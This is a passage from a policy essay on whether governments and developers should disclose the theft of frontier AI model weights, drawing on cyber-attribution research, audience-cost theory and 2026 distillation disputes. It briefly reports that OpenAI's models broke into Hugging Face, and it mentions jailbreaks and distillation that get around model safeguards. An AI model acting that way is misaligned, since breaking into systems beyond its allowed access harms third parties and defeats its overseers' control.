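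Mandia, whose company benefited from its openness, nevertheless asked Congress to create a confidential system. He said companies were slow to share information because they feared lawsuits and other consequences of disclosure. He wanted a small group of government agencies and private companies to exchange warnings quickly, and suggested learning from a US aviation program that collects voluntary safety reports without punishing the people who make them. His own company would be an obvious candidate for the group. Still, the proposal would help in the first few days of a theft, when the facts are uncertain and speed matters more than reaching everyone.

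The opposite worry is that a public warning would advertise the stolen copy. Despite his doubts about resale value, Banerjee suggests that other governments might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model. Buyers of stolen goods risk fraud, and a statement from the developer would confirm that a genuine copy exists. It would do less to prove that any particular seller has it, especially if the developer withholds details that a buyer could use to check.

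The Shadow Brokers tried to sell the NSA's tools before giving them away, and made little money despite worldwide press coverage. This is only weak evidence that publicity does not attract buyers, because hacking tools lose much of their value once software makers know about them, while a stolen model would stay useful for longer. The governments most able to pay also have intelligence services, so they might hear about the theft without an announcement. The risk that an announcement would attract buyers is probably greatest with criminals, who have fewer other ways to find out.

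A public warning could also alarm people without giving them anything useful to do. During the WannaCry attack, 46 NHS trusts in England reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems because central advice did not reach them in time, and losing email made them harder to advise. They were reacting to a real attack, and shutting down may have protected some of them. But a vague announcement that a dangerous AI model was in unknown hands could lead to similar shutdowns when no attack was under way.

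FireEye avoided much of this problem by publishing its countermeasures along with the news. A developer could not offer anything as precise, but it could say which systems to update first, which requests to verify and where to report a suspected attack. If the developer has no advice ready, a short delay to prepare some is easier to justify than an immediate announcement, provided nobody is already using the model in attacks.

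Whether a theft calls for a public warning on safety grounds depends on who has the model and how they use it. If a foreign state holds the only copy and uses it for research, families and hospitals can do little with the news, and governments and other developers could take most of the useful precautions after a limited warning. If criminals have the model, or nobody knows who does, the people at risk are too numerous and scattered to warn privately. Even then, the public does not need the full capability profile, which would help potential buyers of the stolen model more than it would help households.

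## Would publicity push a government to escalate?

If a foreign state steals a frontier model, the victim's government may fear that announcing the theft would drag it into a confrontation it does not want. The argument has three steps:

1. News of the theft makes people angry at the state behind it.
2. Their anger makes restraint politically costly for their leader.
3. The leader retaliates more strongly than planned.

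The argument applies mainly to announcements that name a culprit. People can't easily demand revenge on an unknown thief, although many Americans would probably assume it was China.

Something similar may have happened in February 2023, after people in Montana photographed a Chinese surveillance balloon that the US military had been tracking for days. The Pentagon acknowledged the balloon on February 2, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing on February 3, and a US fighter jet shot the balloon down on February 4. President Biden said he had ordered the shootdown on February 1, before the Pentagon's statement, so publicity probably had more to do with the postponed trip than with the shootdown. The confrontation did not escalate further.

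### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Austin Carson, one of the political scientists behind the "disclosure dilemma", made a detailed case for this kind of silence in his 2018 book *Secret Wars*. According to a review by Winter-Levy (2019), *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Carson warns that when rival states clash, hawks at home may force leaders to respond aggressively, and each side may assume the worst about the other's intentions. He argues that secrecy reduces both dangers, because the public cannot demand a response to something it does not know about, and a state that hides its role signals that it wants to avoid an open challenge.

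During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American and allied aircraft. In late 1951 and early 1952, US intelligence agencies described a "de facto air war" involving as many as 30,000 Russians and more than 150 aircraft a day. The Soviet Union hid their involvement, and the US government also kept it secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later. Carson calls this collusion, though the two governments mostly cooperated without explicit agreement.

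A US president who learned of a Chinese theft could likewise tell Beijing privately that the United States knew and say nothing in public. On Carson's theory, this could help limit escalation even after a newspaper had reported the theft, as long as neither government confirmed it. Winter-Levy notes that states have limited conflicts by refusing to acknowledge operations that almost everyone knew about.

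But in Korea both sides were still fighting, and each could keep its own part limited. A thief that already has a full copy of the weights has much less to hold back. If the victim stays silent, the thief may conclude that it can safely steal the next model too. If the victim also spies on the thief, it might get something in return for its silence, since each government may then play down what it catches the other doing.

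The Soviet and American governments also had far more control over who knew about the pilots than a government would have over who knew about a model theft. Winter-Levy points out that smartphones, commercial satellite images and private investigators have made covert action harder to hide, and thinks Carson deals with this too briefly. If news of the theft leaked, the leader would also have to answer for hiding it, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

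It is also hard to know how much secrecy helped in Korea, because the declassified records of what American officials knew can't show what voters would have demanded if they had known too.

### Would people want revenge?

In survey experiments, researchers give people randomly chosen descriptions of a cyberattack and ask how their country should respond. Most results suggest that the public is fairly restrained unless the attack kills people.

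Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, even when it did the same damage as a conventional attack. Schneider (2018) presented slides on what appears to be the same experiment, which used nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The versions differed in the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm, such as economic losses or deaths.

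Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) found in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* that deaths can remove this reluctance. In their main experiment, 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched realistic television news reports of terrorist attacks on railways. The reports varied in whether the terrorists used hacking or physical force, and whether anyone died. Support for military strikes was substantially lower after a cyberattack than after a physical attack when nobody died, but equally high after both when people died.

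These results suggest that most people would not demand military action when the government announces a model theft, because the theft would not yet have killed anyone. That could change if the thief later used the model in a deadly attack. People who already knew which state had stolen it might then react much as they would to a bombing.

Confidence about the culprit also matters. In an experiment described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Ryan Shandler, Nathaniel Porter and Eric Jardine asked 2,025 people to compare pairs of scenarios that varied the suspected attacker, how certain intelligence agencies were, the type of retaliation and the risk of a wider conflict. For example, agencies might be 70 percent certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom had in the other.

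People were less supportive of retaliation when they were less certain who was responsible, but their support also depended on the suspect. Shandler told Georgia Tech that people who were 50 percent sure of the culprit leaned more toward retaliation if it was China than if it was England. If a government accuses China with careful qualifications, the public may therefore give those qualifications less weight than the government intended.

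Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, compared cyberattacks with physical attacks and found that support for retaliation depended most on how covert the attack was, meaning the certainty and timing of attribution. The scale of the attack made no clear difference.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey in which 800 people recruited online responded to a hypothetical cyber crisis with another state. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred something more aggressive. The sample does not represent the whole public, and answering a survey is very different from living through weeks of alarming news.

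The SolarWinds hack is a closer comparison in some ways, because it was real and the hackers were spying. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* described a public reluctant to retaliate despite calls for it from both parties. This suggests that a leader may face more pressure from other politicians than from voters. In April 2021, after four months of publicity, the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. That was a mild response to one of the largest known espionage campaigns against the United States.

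None of these experiments involved a stolen AI model. People might be less angry about a theft that damaged nothing and hurt nobody, or angrier if politicians told them the country had lost its lead in AI overnight. In some surveys, Americans become more willing to escalate as economic damage grows, but Hedgecock and Sukin's results point the other way, so it is unclear whether the model's value would matter.

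### Would anger force a leader's hand?

Even angry voters may not insist on a dangerous response. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler, 2026) argues that public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis. Most people know too little about cyber operations to tell how severe one is, so a leader can satisfy demands for retaliation with a cyberattack instead of military force.

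Escalation would be riskier after a model theft than after most hacks. The obvious targets would be the data centers running the stolen model, and the thief might see sabotage there as an attack on its entire AI program. The sabotage could therefore provoke a serious reaction even if the government's own voters considered it modest.

Officials may also want to escalate without public pressure. For *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor, and they used either a cyberattack or conventional weapons. Each cadet chose a response, from doing nothing to using physical force against a state.

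After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose to escalate, for example by answering with physical force or by striking the state behind an insurgent group. Only 5 percent escalated after an armed attack, partly because the study's design left them fewer ways to do so. But the cadets were not choosing at random, since 54 percent escalated after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, compared with the 43 percent that random choices would have produced.

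The cadets escalated more often after attacks that a state could deny, but their responses to those attacks were milder. Of those who read that the Iranian army had attacked, 27 percent wanted to use physical force against Iran. Of those who read that Iranian-sponsored insurgents had attacked, only 7 percent did, even though 71 percent thought the group had strong ties to Iran.

These results give some support to the worry that naming a culprit could lead to escalation. A state that steals a model will probably deny it, and a convincing public accusation makes the denial harder to maintain. A government that would have made a small response against the hackers might then make a larger one against the state that sent them.

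However, the cadets mostly said they were trying to deter future attacks and avoid a wider war, and they rarely mentioned how others would judge the response. Officials who learned of a theft in secret would have the same reasons to retaliate. Cadets' reactions to casualties are only a rough guide to a president's reaction to stolen files, but their answers cast doubt on the idea that secrecy removes the main pressure to escalate.

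### Whom would people blame?

Publicity may turn people against the developer instead of a foreign state. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of any system that can cause catastrophic harm.

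Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in. They had probably been working on the bill for more than two days, but the incident gave them a good moment to introduce it.

The July incident is weak evidence of how Congress would react to a theft by China, because OpenAI's own models did the damage and lawmakers had no foreign state to blame. After a foreign theft, lawmakers could punish both the thief and the developer. The letters described earlier give some idea of what to expect, since members of Congress who were worried about Chinese espionage questioned American companies.

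A kill switch would not work on a stolen copy. A developer that expects new restrictions if it announces a theft has another reason to stay silent, even if its government does not fear a foreign confrontation.

People can also direct their anger at those who had nothing to do with the theft. Shandler and colleagues found that anger, rather than fear, explained why people who saw attacks wanted retaliation. They also cite research showing that angry people may support punishing groups that merely resemble the culprit. If a government accused China, those groups could include the many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies. The government could reduce this risk somewhat by accusing a particular agency or hacking unit instead of "the Chinese".

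The suspected breaches of the CIA and FBI described earlier may provide a more recent test, but the news broke only a day ago, and it is too early to say whether it will create pressure for retaliation. The White House and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post. The *New York Times* got the story from US officials, so a president who wanted to hide a model theft might not be able to.

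### What happens if the public is never told?

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, describes a theft that leads to escalation without public pressure. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House.

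The president then authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the model. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main AI data center off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

The *AI 2027* scenario describes no public announcement of the theft. In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about the dangerous behavior of a newer OpenBrain model, and Congress subpoenas the company and the administration. These events are fictional, so they can't show that secrecy leads to escalation. They do illustrate a weakness in the argument for silence, since China would know about the American cyberattacks whether or not American voters did.

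Secrecy could also make a reckless response more likely. A handful of officials would have to decide how sure they were of the culprit, how much the stolen model would help the culprit and whether sabotage would work. If they were wrong about any of these, few people could correct them. Outside experts might not have all the evidence either, but if the theft were public they could ask for it, as they did after the US government blamed North Korea for the Sony attack.

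If a government had secretly blamed a foreign state for the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI came forward, it could have retaliated against a country that was not involved.

The United States has used secrecy to widen a war. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese bases in neutral Cambodia for fourteen months from March 1969. The Nixon administration told only a few members of Congress, and the military falsified records of where the bombs had fallen. Secrecy may have limited the confrontation in the way Carson describes, because North Vietnam denied having troops in Cambodia and so could not easily protest attacks on them. But the secrecy also kept Congress from debating whether to bomb Cambodia.

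A secret response to a model theft might also include a rushed program to build more powerful AI. Outside researchers couldn't point out flaws in a program they didn't know about, and officials could more easily accept risks that they would struggle to defend in public.

Whether publicity makes escalation more likely depends partly on who is more hawkish, the leader or the public. Angry lawmakers and voters could press a cautious president to escalate, while an aggressive president might show more restraint if the public knew. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research showing that cadets and military officers are more hawkish than civilians, and most people in the Monkey Cage experiment chose to de-escalate. If the public felt the same way about a model theft, secrecy would leave the decision to a group more inclined to use force.

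Winter-Levy asks how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public to avoid a wider war. Such deception is easier to defend when the alternative might be war between nuclear powers, as in Korea. It is harder to defend after a model theft, because people may need to protect themselves from the stolen model. Voters also can't judge their government's AI policy properly if they don't know that a rival has their country's best model.

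A government could limit the pressure to escalate by choosing its response before it announces the theft. The Biden administration did this after SolarWinds, when it formally blamed Russian intelligence and announced sanctions on the same day. Officials had time to choose a response calmly, and voters had an actual response to judge. But the public could question the decision only after the government had made it. Lawmakers with access to classified information could question it earlier, but only if the administration told them about the theft.

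## Does a public accusation show resolve?

The domestic pressure that could push a government into a confrontation can also make its threats more credible, if a foreign state expects voters to punish a leader who backs down. A government might therefore name the state that stole a frontier model to show that it will not tolerate another theft. But an accusation does little to show this unless the government also says what it will do.

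### Why a public threat can be believable

States have reason to doubt threats because anyone can make one. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1994), explains why they might believe some of them. A leader who makes a public threat and does not carry it out suffers politically at home, which is called an audience cost. If that cost is high enough, the leader would rather carry out the threat than back down, and the other side knows this.

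A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this. A government learns that a foreign state has stolen a model and threatens sanctions if the thief steals another. It doesn't demand that the thief delete its copy, because nobody could check. The sanctions would hurt the government's own exporters as well as the thief. The variable A is the audience cost.

| Outcome | Victim's payoff | Thief's payoff |
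|---|---|---|
| The thief stops stealing | 5 | 0 |
| The thief steals again and the victim backs down | 0 − A | 4 |
| The thief steals again and the victim imposes sanctions | −3 | −4 |

If the government makes the threat in private, A is zero. After another theft, the government would get a payoff of 0 from backing down and −3 from imposing sanctions, so it would back down. The thief can work this out and therefore steals again.

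Suppose the government makes the threat in public and A is 5. Backing down would now give it −5, so it would impose sanctions. The thief would rather stop than face them, so the government gets what it wants without imposing any.

If the audience cost A is only 2, the government would still back down. The thief would steal again, and the government would end up with a payoff of −2, worse than if it had made no public threat. In this game, a public threat helps only if the audience cost is greater than 3, the cost of the sanctions.

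A real thief would not know the government's payoffs. With the numbers in the table, it would stop if it thought the chance of sanctions was above 50 percent. Fearon argues that audience costs also help the thief judge that chance, because they discourage bluffing.

Suppose a government loses 2 if it backs down from a public threat (A = 2). Imposing sanctions would lose 30 percent of governments 1 and the rest 3, so only the first group would carry out the threat. If every government made the threat, the thief would ignore it, and the bluffers would each lose 2. In equilibrium, the reluctant governments bluff about 43 percent of the time, so half of all threats are genuine, and the thief gives in to about 29 percent of all threats. If A were zero, no government would impose sanctions and no threat would work.

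### An accusation without a threat

If a government announces a theft and names the culprit but promises no response, it has made no commitment it could break, so A stays close to zero and the thief has no new reason to stop.

The announcement may even encourage the thief. Before it, the thief could not be sure whether the victim had noticed the theft or was quietly preparing sanctions. If months then pass without a response, the thief and other states learn that the victim knew about the theft and let it go.

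A vague promise shows little resolve. If a leader promises to "respond at a time of our choosing", voters can't easily tell when the leader has broken the promise. Backing out is much harder if the leader has promised to sanction a named company within 30 days of the next theft.

An accusation can also show resolve if a government must give up something valuable to make it. Fearon later distinguished signals that involve an immediate loss from threats that tie a leader's hands. A government that gives up a valuable intelligence source to prove its case has shown that it takes the theft seriously. But it loses the source whether or not it imposes sanctions, so the thief may still doubt that sanctions will follow.

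### Do voters punish empty threats?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, so they rarely do.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier.
- Voters care about their country's reputation and honor even if the leader has made no threat.
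- Authoritarian governments do not see democratic leaders' threats in the way the theory assumes.

The third reason suggests that even a bare accusation could create some pressure to act. If voters think a theft humiliated their country, they may punish a leader for doing nothing about it, even if the leader had promised nothing. But the thief still wouldn't know what the government would do, and the surveys in the previous section suggest that the pressure would be modest.

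Evidence of audience costs has been easier to find in experiments than in historical research. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that the president threatened force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

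Later experiments suggest that leaders who back down can avoid much of this disapproval. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 2012) found that voters were more forgiving if the president said new information had justified backing down. A leader could easily say this after a model theft, because evidence about hackers is often incomplete and secret. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, 2016) found that some of the disapproval came from people who disliked the threat of force itself, so studies like Tomz's may overstate how much voters care about consistency.

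These experiments concerned military force, and voters would probably care less about a threat of sanctions over stolen files. The audience cost might easily be lower than the cost of the sanctions, as in the version of the game where A is 2. The historical evidence may also understate audience costs. If leaders avoid threats that they might not carry out, researchers will find few leaders who were punished for empty threats, even if the punishment would be severe.

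### Other reasons to name a culprit

Showing resolve is only one possible aim of a public accusation, and an accusation that fails to show resolve can still achieve another aim. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets set out a framework for deciding when a government should name the state behind an intrusion. They argue that more public attribution is not always better, and that a government needs a consistent goal while weighing the risks of each case.

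Deterrence depends most on what follows the accusation. A state that expects only a public accusation has little reason not to steal a model worth billions of dollars.

A government may instead want to establish a **norm**, a shared view of what states should not do. The United States has long distinguished spying for national security, which it does itself, from stealing trade secrets to help companies. Stealing a frontier model doesn't fit this distinction well, because a government could use the same copy for military planning and give it to a commercial laboratory. So an accuser would have to say which rule the thief had broken.

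A government may have to compromise on wording to get allies to join an accusation. In July 2021 the United States and its allies criticized China over attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The United States blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but the European Union said only that hackers had operated from Chinese territory. More countries joined the criticism than would have if Washington had insisted on its own wording, but China could exploit the differences between the statements.

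The domestic audience for an accusation may be companies and lawmakers more than voters. Even if it doesn't frighten the thief, an accusation can persuade developers to spend more on security, help a bill pass, or distract from the government's own failure to prevent the theft.

### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

The best-known test of public accusations began in May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged the five Chinese military officers mentioned earlier with hacking five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and a labor union. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity. None of the officers has stood trial.

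In April 2015, President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacked trade secrets. At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington a few weeks later. He sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, ahead for several days of talks.

On September 25, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. China admitted no past theft, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

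People have explained what happened next in three ways:

1. **American pressure worked.** Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell, and Beijing made its promise only when sanctions seemed close.
2. **China was changing anyway.** Xi was reorganizing the military and fighting corruption, so he had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking companies for profit. The decline that FireEye found began more than a year before the agreement.
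3. **The theft continued in other forms.** More skilled hackers, many of them working for China's civilian intelligence service, may have replaced the noisy military teams.

The timing is evidence against giving the agreement most of the credit. It fits the charges better, though not well enough to rule out the other two explanations. There is also direct evidence that theft continued. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to get into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and American officials said China had broken its promise.

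Commercial theft probably became less frequent for a few years, partly because of American pressure, and then rose again. The charges alone probably would not have produced the agreement, since China responded to them by ending talks. China agreed after the United States had prepared a specific penalty that it could still withhold. Mandiant's 2013 report had exposed the same military unit without any penalty, and the hackers soon went back to work.

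### What the United States alleged in 2026

Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, made the first of two major accusations in 2026. On April 23 he sent federal departments a memo on "adversarial distillation", according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Some readers thought he had accused China of stealing the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models.

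The memo's central passage, quoted in Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), accuses entities "principally based in China" of using prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and tens of thousands of proxy accounts, to extract capabilities. This is distillation, and the passage doesn't mention copied weights. Kratsios may have contributed to the confusion between the two, since MeriTalk quotes him as writing on X that the campaigns were meant to "steal American AI".

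In the memo, Kratsios promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. A government can explore measures for years without adopting any, so this promise created almost no audience cost. Defense One (2026) noted that he also named no companies. Uren called the plans reasonable but underwhelming and compared them to ineffective American responses to twenty years of Chinese theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms.

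Kratsios also played down what the distillers had gained. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time. He may be right, but saying so makes a strong response look less necessary.

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on September 8 was more specific. The agencies named six companies and listed the American models that each had allegedly used. For example, they said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is again an allegation of distillation, not weight theft. The agencies recommended three immediate actions, all for American AI companies to take.

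Publishing so much detail also gave the accused something to dispute. The agencies said DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The agencies may have got the dates wrong, and the mistake does not disprove the wider allegation. But in a dispute over a stolen model, a similar error could help the thief persuade other governments that the accuser was careless.

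### How China replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to Uren. In July, senior US officials went further and said Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. In response, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (Reuters, *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying*, 2026).

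After the September advisory, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but it also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

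China's threat was clearer than the American one in that the ministry said what would trigger a response, though not what the response would be. The September advisory recommended defenses, and the April memo promised only to explore penalties.

Chinese officials and scholars have also read the accusations as a sign of weakness. The commerce ministry said they reflected American anxiety, and a commentary published by Fudan University described them as a sign of deeper unease about China's progress, especially its openly available models. The ministry would probably have said this whatever it believed. Still, an accuser can't control whether others take its public complaint as a warning or as an admission that it is losing its lead.

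### Did the companies stop?

At least some distillation probably continued after the April memo. The agencies said that by mid-2026 Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October Anthropic reported further industrial-scale distillation attempts against its Claude models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements. The review found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Papers and patents can appear long after the work they describe, so the review is weak evidence about what companies did after September.

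There is better evidence that distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards. According to Zhou, Anthropic's new safeguards include limits on editing a conversation's history, a technique distillers could use to extract a model's reasoning.

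A new US rule may slow the companies further. Since November 19, the Commerce Department has required licenses meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses that access entirely, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times.

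If these accounts are right, Chinese companies slowed down because they were losing access to models and chips, and there is no sign that the accusations persuaded them to stop. The advisory may have helped by encouraging American companies to defend themselves, though some had started earlier. The chip rule may be the trade restriction that officials threatened in July, but it also closes a gap in existing export controls, so it might have come anyway. Zhou noted that, as of mid-October, the United States had not added any of the companies over distillation to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organizations.

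Safeguards against distillation would not stop a thief who already had the weights. Limits on computing power could still slow the thief down, but a government can tighten those limits without accusing anyone.

### A private protest backed by a threat

A government can instead tell the thief privately what it knows and what it will do if there is another theft. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki explains why this can work. A leader who gives in to a public threat may also suffer politically at home. Keeping the threat private removes that risk and makes it easier to comply.

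In the earlier game, suppose the thief's leaders would get −3 instead of 0 if they stopped after a public threat. They would then stop only if they thought the chance of sanctions was above 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent after a private threat. If they put the chance at 70 percent, they would stop after a private threat but not after a public one.

A private threat has no audience cost to make it believable, so the thief needs some other reason to expect sanctions. The government could show the thief a finished list of targets or point to past threats it has carried out. The government might also expect sanctions to deter other states. If that benefit were worth 4, the government's payoff from imposing sanctions would be 1 instead of −3, and it would prefer imposing them to backing down even if nobody else knew about the threat.

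The thief must also believe that it can avoid the penalty by complying. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, would require a public list of companies that extract American models' capabilities and would allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that this discretion creates leverage because the president can hold back if a company changes its behavior. By Fearon's argument, however, discretion weakens the threat because the president can also back down. A law could keep the incentive to comply and still make the threat credible by requiring sanctions after a further theft but not after the first.

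The 2015 agreement had some of the advantages of private pressure. The public knew about the charges and the possible sanctions, but the two governments settled the terms in private. Xi could promise to stop without admitting anything, and could present the promise as mutual.

President Obama's private warning to Russia about interfering in the 2016 US election was less successful. Obama later said he had told President Putin that September to "cut it out" or face serious consequences. He said the United States saw no further tampering with the election process, but WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had already stolen. Similarly, a warning about a stolen model might prevent another theft but could not undo the first.

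In April 2026 the Trump administration applied public and private pressure almost simultaneously. The State Department sent Beijing a formal protest, which Just Security dates to April 24, the day after Kratsios' memo. Because the accusation was already public, any change in Chinese companies' behavior could have looked like a concession. Going public first also gave up one of the main advantages of a private protest, the option to go public if it fails. The administration could have sent the protest first, with a deadline.

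A private protest also lets the government withdraw a mistaken accusation without embarrassing itself or the accused. But privacy makes it easy to drop a justified accusation too, because voters will not know that the government backed down. If the thief ignores the deadline and the government does nothing, the thief will have less reason to believe the next threat.

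## Who should decide, and who should be told first?

No single law determines who decides whether to disclose the theft of a frontier model. The developer controls its own statements, and the government its own intelligence, but each needs facts the other has, and either can disrupt the other's plans by speaking first.

### When the developer and the government disagree

A developer that fears lawsuits may want to keep the theft secret while officials want to warn power companies. Officials would then need the developer's help, because only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do. Conversely, a publicly traded developer may want to announce the theft quickly to avoid accusations of concealment, while officials want to delay the announcement to keep watching the thief, protect an informant or avoid disrupting a summit.

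Officials may also disagree with one another. The NSA might want to watch the thief while CISA wants every company to close the flaw the thief used. The US government handles a similar conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Under a charter published in 2017, civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury take part, and the group reconsiders every undisclosed flaw each year. No such procedure is publicly known for stolen models.

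The White House's AI framework offers little help to a developer that has just discovered a theft and needs written guidance right away. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, officials presented the framework at a meeting in early August 2026 but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory.

Sometimes the developer and the government will both prefer silence. The developer would worry about its investors, and people would ask officials why they had not prevented the theft. Nobody involved in the decision would then represent the hospitals and software makers that a warning could protect. Toner told senators that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that could help governments and the public reduce risks.

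### Can the government stop a company from speaking?

Officials can ask a developer to stay quiet, but they would struggle to force it to. American courts almost never let the government block a statement in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A company's short announcement that its model was stolen would be much harder to block than an article on bomb design.

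Officials have more control over what they tell the developer than over what it finds out for itself. The government can classify only information that it owns, produced or controls. A developer that spotted the theft in its own logs can generally say so, but an executive who learned the thief's identity in a classified briefing could commit a crime by repeating it. It may later be hard to show which facts came from the briefing, so the developer should write down what it knows, and when it learned it, before accepting one.

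Other powers are narrower than they seem. The Attorney General's delay lets a listed company postpone its SEC filing but does not forbid it to speak. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from phone and internet companies and bar the recipient from revealing the demand, but that ban does not cover a theft the company already knew about. Defense contractors often need approval to release unpublished information about their contract work, which could matter if the thief took a version of the model built for the military.

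Informal pressure may work better than any of these. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. A developer that knows officials can do this may comply with a request for silence without asking whether it is legally binding. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties to suppress speech the government dislikes, but may not coerce them. It is unclear when a request for secrecy on national-security grounds would become coercion.

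### Can it make a company speak?

Officials can get the facts for themselves more easily than they can make a company tell the public. Congress, grand juries and agencies such as the FTC can issue subpoenas. But apart from the duties described earlier, no federal law clearly lets an official order a developer to announce a theft. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers to tell the government who held their weights and how they protected them. The order did not require public statements, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

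Congress could authorize the government to order an announcement, within limits. Courts usually accept laws that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts, at least in advertising. But in 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that required companies to say their products had not been found free of minerals financing armed groups in central Africa. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to say that someone copied the weights on a given date, but they might not uphold a requirement to accuse a foreign state on evidence the company could not check.

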